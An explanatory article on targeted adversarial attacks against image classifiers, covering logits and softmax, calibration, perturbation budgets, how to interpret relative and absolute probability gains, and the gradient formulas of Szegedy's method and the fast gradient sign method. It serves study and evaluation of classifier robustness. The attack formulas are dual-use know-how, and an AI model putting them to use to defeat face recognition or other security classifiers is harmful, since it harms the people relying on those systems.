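# Targeted manipulation of image classifiers and how to read changes in label probabilities

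## How an image classifier arrives at a label, and what it means to choose another

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) come from training on labelled examples. They do well on ordinary photographs, but someone who can alter the pixels can often make them err, sometimes with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to notice them, according to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

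The original label is the one a classifier gives the unaltered picture, and it is normally correct. An untargeted change succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted change succeeds only if it produces a specific wrong label chosen in advance, called the target label. The distinction matters in practice for face recognition, where *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the field, distinguishes dodging, in which a face only has to be recognised as somebody else's, from impersonation, in which it has to be recognised as an authorised user's.

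### From pixels to label probabilities

A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity, all whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (a common input size) amounts to 150,528 numbers. The network processes them in a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little on its own.

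A function called softmax then turns the logits into label probabilities. For a list of K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Every result lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to 1. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier has only three labels, and the picture shows a dog:

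| Logits (dog, wolf, teapot) | Dog | Wolf | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 (unaltered picture) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 5, 3, 7 (teapot's logit raised) | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 |
| 0, 3, 1 (dog's logit lowered) | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 (all logits halved) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

If the target label is "teapot", raising its logit from 1 to 7 makes the classifier choose "teapot". Lowering the logit for "dog" instead makes the classifier choose "wolf", which was the runner-up. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave every probability unchanged.

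Equal increases in a logit produce very unequal increases in probability. As the teapot's logit rises from 1 to 3 to 5 to 7, its probability rises from 0.016 to 0.107 to 0.468 to 0.867. Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern in real networks. When they gradually blended 1,000 test pictures into their altered versions, the target label's logit rose in a nearly straight line (the correlation exceeded 0.9), so its probability followed an S-curve, almost flat at first and steep later.

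A softmax probability can differ from the chance that the label is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tests whether the two match, so that of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be correct. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels, an old five-layer network came close to this. A 110-layer ResNet, a more modern design, was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This is partly because a network that already labels nearly all its training pictures correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, and large networks have ample capacity to do so.

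Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out pictures. In the last row of the table, the logits are divided by 2. The top label stays the same, but the teapot's probability rises from 0.016 to 0.090 with no change to the picture. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), confirmed that much of the mismatch is the kind of over- or underconfidence that temperature scaling corrects. It also found that calibration error grew for every model tested when the pictures differed in kind from those seen in training, even after temperature scaling. Deliberately altered pictures also differ from the training pictures, so there is little reason to read a probability of 0.9 for "teapot" as a nine-in-ten chance of a teapot.

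A probability close to 1 does not mean that the label is hard to change. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant (100 in their test) and then removes the division. The absolute values of the finished network's logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without the defence. With logits this large, softmax gave almost all the probability to one label, and several older methods of altering pictures failed because the signal they followed had rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner used the logits instead and changed the label of every picture to the one they had chosen.

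### The picture collections and the networks

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. In its standard test, a classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, from household objects to individual dog breeds. Most research on targeted changes uses ImageNet, often a sample of about 1,000 pictures.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller than ImageNet, with ten labels, such as "frog" and "truck", and pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. Experiments on it take little compute, but having so few labels makes it much easier to move a picture to a chosen wrong one. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size and 100 labels.

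Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and later layers combine these responses to detect larger shapes. ResNet, VGG and Inception are well-known families of convolutional networks.

A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into square patches and can combine information across all of them from the first layer on. This design makes it less dependent on local texture than a convolutional network, and an image change computed on a convolutional network may not have the same effect on a ViT.

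CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network, trained together to give a photograph and its caption similar internal representations. To use it as a classifier, someone writes the candidate labels as short phrases, and the similarity between the picture and each phrase determines that label's logit. Adding a phrase to the list lowers the probability of all the others, even if the picture stays the same.

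Adversarial training is a defence in which engineers repeatedly compute altered pictures that fool the network in its current state, and train it to label them correctly. Networks trained this way resist small changes much better, but are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### How much of the picture may change

Experimenters set a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, because without a limit they could simply replace the photograph of the dog with one of a teapot. Carlini and Wagner describe three common ways of measuring the change, with each intensity on a scale from 0 to 1.

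The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, so limiting it caps how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. The Euclidean distance (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The pixel count (L0) is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

These measures can give very different results. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives a pixel count of 1, and both the largest change and the Euclidean distance are 1.0. Shifting all 50,176 pixels by 1/255 reduces the largest change to 0.004, but the Euclidean distance is still 0.88, nearly the same as for the single pixel, even though the dot is obvious and the change of shade is invisible. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best measure and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

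Work on unseen models often limits changes to 16/255, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this limit as common practice. Each red, green or blue value may rise or fall by up to 16 steps out of 255, about 6% of the full range, so a middle grey of 128 may end anywhere between 112 and 144. Changing every value by the same amount would modestly brighten or darken the picture, but here each colour value in each pixel can change in its own direction. The result can show as faint grain in a clear sky and be invisible in grass. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) allowed larger changes, up to 38/255 or about 15% of the range, to obtain many pictures that would fool more than one network.

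A saved picture holds only whole-number intensities, so rounding can spoil very small changes. This happened to some of Carlini and Wagner's changes, so they adjusted individual pixel values to repair them and counted only valid pictures. Ten years later, Wang and colleagues still found several studies that test unrounded numbers, and they recommend saving each picture in a standard format before scoring it.

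### What the attacker can reach

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. They can then calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the target label's logit, and alter all the pixels accordingly.

With score access, the attacker can use the model only through an interface. They submit a picture, read the scores it returns, change the picture and try again. Some interfaces return only the winning label, so the attacker can't tell whether a change raised the target label's score from 0.001 to 0.2.

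An attacker with no access to the model he wants to fool, the victim model, cannot even test pictures on it. He computes the altered picture on a model he has, the surrogate model, and hopes the picture also fools the victim. These settings are not sharply separated. Carlini and Wagner defend their assumption of full access by citing earlier work in which researchers trained a substitute from a model's answers alone, then used it to fool the original.

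### One chosen label out of a thousand

The 2017 survey points out that the targeted and untargeted aims coincide when there are only two labels. With 1,000 labels, an untargeted change has 999 acceptable outcomes. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every target label and keeping the one that needs the smallest change. A label fixed in advance therefore needs at least as large a change, and on average a larger one. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, reports both larger changes and lower success rates for targeted attacks.

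How much more change is needed depends on how it is measured. Carlini and Wagner took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a convolutional network, labelled correctly, and used full access to the network to find small changes. The first three rows below give the average changes from three methods, each designed to keep a different measure low. The last row gives the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, an older technique that takes one step in a calculated direction.

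| Carlini and Wagner, Inception v3 | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Largest change to a value | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Success of the one-step method | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Reaching a random target label took changing more than eight times as many pixels as reaching any wrong label, but the largest change to a single pixel was only one and a half times as big. All three newer methods succeeded on every picture in every column. With full access and a good method, a chosen label therefore requires a larger change but is still reached every time. Even that change is small, since 0.006 is about a tenth of the 16/255 budget. The one-step method almost never reaches a chosen label, although it looks perfect when judged on untargeted success alone.

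Without access to the victim model, an attacker can find it much harder to produce a chosen label than just any wrong one, even under the larger budget. Wang and colleagues computed pictures on ResNet-50 and tried them on a vision transformer. One method, BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture during the calculation, produced a wrong label in 54.3% of cases and the chosen label in 4.4%. Another, L2T, which learns which transformations to apply, produced them in 63.2% and 41.5% of cases. These rates aren't directly comparable because the targeted runs had 300 steps and the untargeted runs had 10. On one victim model, Visformer, L2T did better with a chosen label (93.6% against 88.0%), which is hard to explain except by the extra steps.

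Untargeted attacks also succeed easily on ImageNet because many of its labels are very similar. Ozbulak and colleagues collected 289,244 cases, across seven networks, in which an image computed to fool one network also fooled another. In 71% of them, the wrong label had already been among the top five for the unaltered photograph. When the original label was a dog or another canine, the wrong label was a different canine about 84% of the time. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 labels, so wrong labels drawn at random would have been canines only about 13% of the time. Making a network confuse two similar dogs is therefore little evidence that an attacker could have made it choose an unrelated label, such as "teapot".

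Targeting the highest-scoring wrong labels can also expose more mistakes than an untargeted attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared untargeted attacks with attacks aimed in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attacks exposed more errors in 35 of 36 comparisons for one method and 29 of 32 for another. These results don't cover the hundreds of lower-scoring labels in ImageNet.

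A targeted attempt can also end at a label very similar to the target. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) changed pictures only by adding straight black lines, simple enough for a person to draw. Twelve lines changed the label of 87.8% of ImageNet pictures, but steering them to random target labels proved much harder. A picture aimed at "tarantula" might end up labeled "barn spider", which counts as a failure even though the two labels are close in meaning.

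Some target labels are far easier to reach than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as the surrogate and tested the resulting image changes on CIFAR-100 classifiers. Against a ResNet, attacks succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target label was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The proposed explanation is that some labels depend on colours or broad, smooth features, which are hard to imitate with small changes. This can only be part of the explanation, because attacks targeting "road" succeeded 93.1% of the time against a vision transformer. A success rate averaged over target labels can therefore hide a large spread, and labels that are hard to reach on one classifier may be easy on another.

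## What a gain in label probability means when the starting value is small

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels assigns the label "teapot" a probability of 0.0001% for a photograph of a dog, and someone alters the photograph until that probability is 0.1%. "Teapot", the target label, is now 1,000 times as probable, but the classifier still returns "dog". On a second dog photograph, the probability of "teapot" rises only threefold, from 20% to 60%, yet the classifier now returns "teapot".

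We need a few more assumptions to compare the two changes on every common measure. Suppose that in the first photograph, "dog" starts at 90%, and "teapot" ranks 600th among the 1,000 labels before the change and 12th after it. In the second, "dog" starts at 50% and "teapot" ranks second. Suppose also that both changes raise only the logit of "teapot", so all other labels lose the same fraction of their probability. We can then calculate the margins from the probabilities, because the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

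| Measure | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "teapot" | 0.0001% → 0.1% | 20% → 60% |
| Absolute gain | 0.1 points | 40 points |
| Relative gain | 1,000-fold | 3-fold |
| Log-odds | −13.8 → −6.9 (+6.9) | −1.4 → +0.4 (+1.8) |
| Rank | 600th → 12th | 2nd → 1st |
| Target margin | −13.7 → −6.8 (+6.9) | −0.9 → +0.9 (+1.8) |
| Label returned | dog | teapot |

The second change has a much larger absolute gain. A rise from 50.0% to 50.1% is also a gain of 0.1 points, but it changes the log-odds by only 0.004. A reader who sees only "0.1 points" can't tell whether the log-odds changed a lot or hardly at all.

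The relative gain reverses the order, and it doesn't show that the classifier still labels the first photograph a dog. The first change is also larger in log-odds, by almost four to one, and in rank, by 588 places to one. Rank also depends on how close the other labels' probabilities are. When hundreds of labels have nearly equal tiny probabilities, a trivial rise in one label's logit can move it above most of them.

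Only the sign of the target margin shows whether the classifier returns the target label. The sign of the log-odds doesn't, because log-odds of zero correspond to 50%, and among 1,000 labels the target can win with 30% or less if no other label has a higher probability. No single number gives all the information needed to interpret a change, but three numbers per picture give most of it: the probability before, the probability after, and the target margin after.

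### How the baseline limits the relative gain

Let z be the target label's logit, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. Softmax gives the target label a probability of e^z / (e^z + S), so its odds, p/(1 − p), are simply e^z / S. Adding d to the logit multiplies the odds by e^d and leaves S alone. Turning the new odds back into a probability p₁ and dividing by the baseline probability p₀ gives the relative gain:

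$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{e^d}{1 + p_0\,(e^d - 1)}$$

When p₀ is tiny, the denominator is close to 1, so the relative gain is close to e^d. As d grows, the relative gain approaches 1/p₀ but never exceeds it. This limit holds for any alteration, because no probability can exceed 1. The next table shows the effect of the same logit increase, about 6.9 (e^d = 1,000), on four baselines.

| Baseline probability | Probability after | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
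|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0999% | 999 | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 91.0% | 91 | 90.0 points |
| 20% | 99.6% | 5.0 | 79.6 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 49.9 points |

A label's probability can increase a thousandfold only if it starts at 0.1% or less, so a reader who is told only the size of the gain learns mainly that the starting value was low.

Epidemiologists call this ratio the relative risk or risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* points out that the ratio in any single study cannot exceed the inverse of the baseline incidence, and that the major textbooks have not discussed its range well. *Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* gives an example where the five-year risk of death from leukaemia is 0.97. With that same leukaemia risk, the relative risk is about 48 compared with arthritis, which has a risk of 0.02, but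 only 1.4 compared with bone cancer, which has a risk of 0.70 and so leaves almost no room for a higher ratio.

The absolute gain also depends on the baseline, but differently. With e^d = 1,000, it peaks at about 94 percentage points, from a baseline of about 3%, and shrinks as the baseline approaches 0% or 100%. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, proposed a similar curve for medical treatments, with patients at moderate risk gaining the most. They contrasted it with the usual assumption of a constant relative risk, under which the benefit is proportional to the baseline risk. Their curve was a hypothesis that still needed testing, whereas the curve for a softmax classifier follows from the arithmetic if only the target label's logit changes.

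### What relative gains and log-odds are good for

Relative measures have an advantage when baselines are low and vary from picture to picture. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for every yes-or-no outcome. It recommends relative effects because they are generally more stable across baseline risks, so a result applies better to people whose baseline differs.

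The formula above supports this for classifiers, as long as the probabilities stay small. The same rise of 6.9 in the logit produces relative gains of 999 and 990 from baselines of 0.0001% and 0.001%, while the absolute gains differ tenfold. The relative gain is the better measure of how strongly an alteration pushes the classifier toward a label, regardless of the label's starting probability.

The same guideline warns that giving only relative effects leads to overstatement when the outcome is rare. *What’s the Risk* compares risks of 0.2% and 0.1% with risks of 90% and 45%. The risk ratio is 2 in both pairs, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second. In a statin trial cited in *Clinical trial methods for family medicine and primary care*, 7.9% of untreated patients and 5.5% of treated patients had a heart attack within five years, which is a reduction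 of 30% in relative terms and 2.4 percentage points in absolute terms. According to *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, both laypeople and healthcare professionals perceive an effect as larger and more convincing when it is given in relative terms. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* adds that press officers and headline writers often prefer relative risks, partly because they sound more dramatic.

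The wording can also cause some confusion. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines the percent relative effect as the relative risk minus 1, times 100. By that definition, the threefold gain from 20% to 60% is an increase of 200%, and the rise from 0.0001% to 0.1% is an increase of 99,900%.

Another advantage of log-odds is that they have no ceiling. If the other logits do not change, a given rise in the target label's logit raises the log-odds by the same amount at any baseline. The exponential of the change is the odds ratio, which differs from the relative gain in probability. The two are nearly equal only when the outcome is rare, as *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* explains. In the first photograph, the odds ratio is 1,001 and the relative gain is 1,000, but in the second they are 6 and 3, so reporting the odds ratio as a gain in probability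 would double the result.

Log-odds also show progress that is hard to see in the probability. In the first photograph, the log-odds of "teapot" rose by 6.9, which brought its probability to 0.1%. Another 6.9 would bring it to 50%, so the alteration had gone halfway to 50% in log-odds but only 0.2% of the way in probability. An attacker who tries changes one after another and keeps the useful ones needs this kind of early signal. A second gain of the same size may not be possible, however, because the first may have used up the perturbation budget.

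Probabilities are just as uninformative near 1. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Deepshik Sharma (2026) measured this with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network he had trained to tell 70 aircraft families apart. A second network picked out recurring visual patterns in ConvNeXt's internal activations. Sharma then blurred the patch where a pattern was strongest and, as a control, a random patch of the same picture. The measurements are for the correct label, so they show how much evidence the blur removed.

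One of the patterns corresponded mostly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. Blurring it lowered the correct label's logit by 0.784, compared with 0.092 for a random patch, and lowered the margin over the nearest competitor by 1.395, compared with 0.154. But the label's probability fell by only 0.002, slightly less than the 0.003 for the random patch. Neither blur changed the label in any of the 50 cases, so the classifier's dependence on the landing gear was visible in the logits but did not affect the output. Sharma tested only eight patterns and chose them by hand, but the arithmetic behind the mismatch between logits and probability applies to any confident classifier.

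### Averages over many pictures

Suppose an experiment has two pictures. The target label's probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.1% in the first and falls from 20% to 10% in the second. The relative gains are 1,000 and 0.5, so the mean relative gain is about 500, even though the mean probability has nearly halved, from 10% to 5.05%. The alteration has not brought either picture to the target label, and it has moved the second further away.

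Dividing the mean probability after the change by the mean before it gives 0.505, which is much less impressive. But pictures with high baselines dominate this ratio, and the thousandfold rise does not show up in it. Logarithms are of limited help, because the geometric mean of the two gains is about 22 and the mean change in log-odds is +3.0, so both still look like a success.

With more pictures, the logarithmic averages do better. If 99 pictures go from 20% to 10% and one goes from 0.0001% to 0.1%, the mean relative gain is still above 10, but the geometric mean is 0.54 and the median is 0.5, which fairly describe what happened to nearly every picture. Experimenters can avoid most of the trouble by plotting each picture's probability before the change against its probability after, or by grouping the pictures by baseline before averaging.

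Rounding can also hide a very small baseline. If an interface shows probabilities to four decimal places, 0.000001 appears as 0.0000, and the relative gain calculated from that displayed value is undefined. The true baseline could be anything below 0.00005, so a rise to 0.001 might be 20-fold or a millionfold. Some programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but then the size of the gain depends on the constant they picked.

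### Why gains on different classifiers do not compare

A hypothetical classifier gives a picture's original label a logit of 15 and each of the other 999 labels a logit of 0. A second classifier is identical except that it uses a temperature of 2, which halves every logit but doesn't change which label is returned. Someone then alters the picture so that the target label's logit before temperature scaling rises from 0 to 6.9.

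| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label, before | 99.97% | 64.4% |
| Target label, before | 0.00003% | 0.036% |
| Target label, after | 0.031% | 1.11% |
| Relative gain | 1,000-fold | 31-fold |
| Absolute gain | 0.03 points | 1.08 points |
| Change in log-odds | +6.9 | +3.5 |

Both classifiers are equally close to returning the target label, which would take a further 8.1 on the raw logit in each. Yet the first looks about 30 times as easy to manipulate as the second if we compare relative gains, and about 35 times as hard if we compare absolute gains. The higher temperature alone makes the target label over 1,100 times as probable on the unaltered picture, a larger relative increase than the alteration achieves on either classifier.

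The effect is so large because a temperature of 2 takes the square root of every ratio between two probabilities. On the unaltered picture, the original label is 3.3 million times as probable as the target label at temperature 1, and 1,800 times as probable at temperature 2. The alteration closes 46% of the initial gap (6.9 out of 15) in both columns, because this share doesn't depend on the temperature. Anyone with access to the logits can compute it.

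Label smoothing also changes the small probabilities, but it works during training. Ordinarily, engineers train a network towards a probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With label smoothing, they take a fraction α of the probability and spread it evenly over all K labels. In the notation of *MaxSup* (2025), the training goal for label k is

$$s_k = (1 - \alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

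where y_k is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, the goal for each wrong label is 0.01%. A network that met this goal exactly would have baselines 100 times as high as the 0.0001% of the first photograph, and no relative gain on it could exceed 10,000. Without smoothing, training pushes the wrong labels towards zero, and the ceiling rises as they fall. Real networks don't meet their training goals exactly, so these figures only indicate the direction and rough size of the effect.

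Recent measurements suggest that current classifiers differ in calibration, but that the differences don't split neatly between convolutional networks and transformers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six networks on ImageNet. They grouped the predictions by the top label's probability, took the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps to get an expected calibration error. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038.

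The direction of the error had also changed. ConvNeXt was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its probabilities implied. So were two newer transformers, BEiT and EVA, while the older networks tended to be overconfident. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training methods, so their results don't show whether convolution itself caused the difference. All else being equal, an underconfident network gives more probability to the labels it doesn't choose, so those labels have higher baselines and smaller relative gains.

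The vision transformer is also better calibrated than an older convolutional network. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) reports a lower calibration error for a vision transformer than for a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, at every brightness from 50% darker to 50% brighter. But after Hekler and colleagues retrained their networks on four collections of medical pictures, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four.

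Other medical studies report the temperature that best calibrates each network. A temperature below 1 enlarges the logits, which corrects underconfidence. Medhansh Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on brain scans with label smoothing of 0.1. Both were underconfident, and the best temperature averaged 0.62.

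On a similar collection of scans, Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, found temperatures between 0.58 and 0.64 for six networks, with convolutional networks and transformers mixed across that range. Training one of the convolutional networks with a different batch size and input scaling moved its temperature from 0.59 to 0.68, a larger difference than any among the six. Training details that a paper on image attacks might not mention can therefore affect the small probabilities more than the choice of architecture does.

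A larger gap appears in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of cervical cell images. The best temperature was 0.25 for Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and 0.40 on average for DenseNet121, a convolutional network. Suppose both networks give a label one hundredth of the top label's probability. After calibration, that fraction would be about one hundred-millionth on the transformer and one hundred-thousandth on the convolutional network. The label's baseline would then be about a thousand times as high on the convolutional network, even though calibration left accuracy unchanged to four decimal places. The true gap may be larger still, since 0.25 was the lowest temperature the search allowed.

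Calibrating each classifier before comparing the gains would remove some of the arbitrariness. But Hekler and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, test only the probability of the top label. A good score on that test doesn't establish that a label at 0.0001% is right once in a million times, and checking that would take millions of pictures.

A temperature fitted on ordinary pictures may also not suit altered ones. When Hekler and colleagues degraded their pictures with noise, blur and similar faults, temperature scaling made EVA's calibration worse at the two strongest levels. Without temperature scaling, the calibration of the newer networks improved as the pictures got worse, because the networks started out underconfident and their confidence fell less than their accuracy. This qualifies the 2021 finding that calibration error grew for every model on unfamiliar pictures. Deliberate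 alterations may affect confidence differently from blur and noise. For comparing architectures, the targeted success rate is safer than any average of probabilities, because changing the temperature does not affect it.

### What to compare a gain with

The baseline probability should come from the unaltered picture after the same resizing, rounding and saving as the altered one, since these steps alone can change small probabilities. Deepshik Sharma took a similar precaution in a second experiment, where he switched off patterns inside the network instead of blurring the picture. His method rebuilt the network's activations imperfectly before switching anything off, so he used the rebuilt activations with every pattern left on as his baseline.

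To find out how much of a gain comes from disturbing the picture at all, an experimenter can test random changes of the same size. Each test moves every colour value up or down at random by the full perturbation budget and records the target label's probability. If many such tests show that random noise often raises "teapot" 300-fold, a 1,000-fold gain is a modest result. In Sharma's blurring experiment, a larger blur changed the label in 22.0% of cases around the chosen patches and 4.5% around random patches, so about a fifth of the raw effect would have appeared wherever he blurred.

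A target label can gain probability just because an alteration weakens the original label. If the original label falls from 99.9% to 90%, the probability left for all the other labels grows from 0.1% to 10%. If their logits don't change, each of them, including the target label, gains 100-fold. Dividing the target label's relative gain by that of a typical other label removes this effect, because the softmax denominator cancels. If "teapot" rises 1,000-fold and the typical label 100-fold, only a factor of 10 is specific to "teapot".

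A classifier may also favour certain labels for altered inputs in general. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) found that four standard attacks on a spoken-command classifier considerably changed the overall mix of labels it returned, and that different attacks could produce similar mixes. If image classifiers behave the same way, a favoured label would gain probability whichever target the attacker chose. One could test for this by checking whether the label also gains probability when pictures are altered to target other labels.

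If probability were spread evenly over 1,000 labels, each would have 0.1%. The thousandfold gain in the first photograph raised "teapot" to exactly that chance level. Success rates can also be compared with chance. Random labelling would hit the target label about once in 1,000 pictures on average, and there would be about a 2% chance of four or more hits.

One divided by the number of labels is the right chance rate only if the labels are equally common. Asare tested whether the collection a tumour scan came from, out of two, could be predicted from a network's internal representation of the scan, and the accuracy was between 82.3% and 86.4%. Always naming the larger collection would have scored 71.4%, so that is the right chance rate for comparison, rather than 50%.

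The victim model's errors on unaltered pictures matter most for untargeted success rates. In the ImageNet comparison by Hekler and colleagues, the vision transformer mislabelled 18.2% of the unaltered pictures and ConvNeXt 13.8%. If every wrong label counts as a success, an attack that changes nothing would score those same percentages. A targeted attack that changes nothing succeeds only on pictures that already receive the target label. Their share is normally close to zero for a random target, but it can be substantial if the pictures show dogs and the target is a similar breed. Experimenters can exclude pictures that the victim model already gets wrong, but to compare several models they then need pictures that all of them label correctly.

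## Following the gradient with full access to the model

The experiment that started research on adversarial examples already used a target label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, labelled correctly and altered them until it labelled every one "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. They magnified the changes tenfold to make them visible in print.

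They treated the task as a search for the smallest change that works. Let x be the picture, r the change, f the classifier and l the target label. The search is then to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where the last condition keeps all m colour values within their valid range. The trouble is the condition f(x + r) = l. The returned label stays the same until the moment it flips, so it gives no hint of whether a change is going the right way. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the target label's probability rises (usually the negative logarithm of that probability, called cross-entropy). They then minimised

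$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$$

with a standard optimisation routine, and repeated this for different values of c. The constant sets the price of changing the picture. If it is too high, the picture barely moves and keeps its original label, and if it is too low, the picture changes more than it needs to. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest c that yields the target label, but as the formula stands, the closest picture comes from the largest one.)

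They reported labels and distances for the ostrich pictures but no probabilities, so we can't work out how much the probability of "ostrich" rose. Their noise control shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. They ran it on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits with ten labels. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 in size made one small network mislabel every digit. In the same network, random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the deliberate change, caused errors on 5% of the digits.

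### The panda and the single step

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the most famous altered picture by changing a photograph of a panda without aiming for a particular label. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled the result "gibbon". *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the picture, gives the probability of "panda" as 57.7% before the change and that of "gibbon" as 99.3% after it.

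These percentages belong to different labels, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the baseline for "gibbon". It was at most 42.3%, because "panda" had 57.7%. The probability of "gibbon" therefore rose by at least 57 percentage points, or a factor of at least 99.3 / 42.3, about 2.3. If the baseline was 0.1%, it rose by a factor of 993. Nobody chose "gibbon" in advance. The calculation changed the picture to make "panda" less likely, and "gibbon" happened to become the most probable label.

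Goodfellow and colleagues changed each value in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store a change that small. Someone who had to send GoogLeNet a picture file would have needed a slightly larger change.

Goodfellow and colleagues computed it in one step. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per colour value, and each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The computer gets the whole list from a single backward pass through the network. If g is the gradient, a small change η alters the loss by approximately

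$$\eta_1 g_1 + \eta_2 g_2 + \dots + \eta_n g_n$$

Suppose no value may change by more than ε. Each term is then largest when η has size ε and the same sign as g, whatever the size of g. Applying this to the loss for the original label y gives the fast gradient sign method, which pushes the picture away from that label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

To aim at a target label t, the attacker uses the loss for t and goes downhill instead of uphill:

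$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, t)\big)$$

It helps to write out what the targeted step pushes on. With cross-entropy, the loss is −ln p_t, and its downhill direction works out as

$$\nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of the target's probability points in the direction that most raises the target's logit relative to the average of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. If a classifier is almost certain that a picture shows a dog, this average is nearly the same as the logit for "dog", so the step raises "teapot" and lowers "dog" together. But a third label with a probability of 0.1% hardly affects the average. The same step may raise that label's logit even more than the one for "teapot", and this would have little effect on the calculation until the label became probable. With 1,000 labels, this could happen to any of the 998 labels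 other than "dog" and "teapot".

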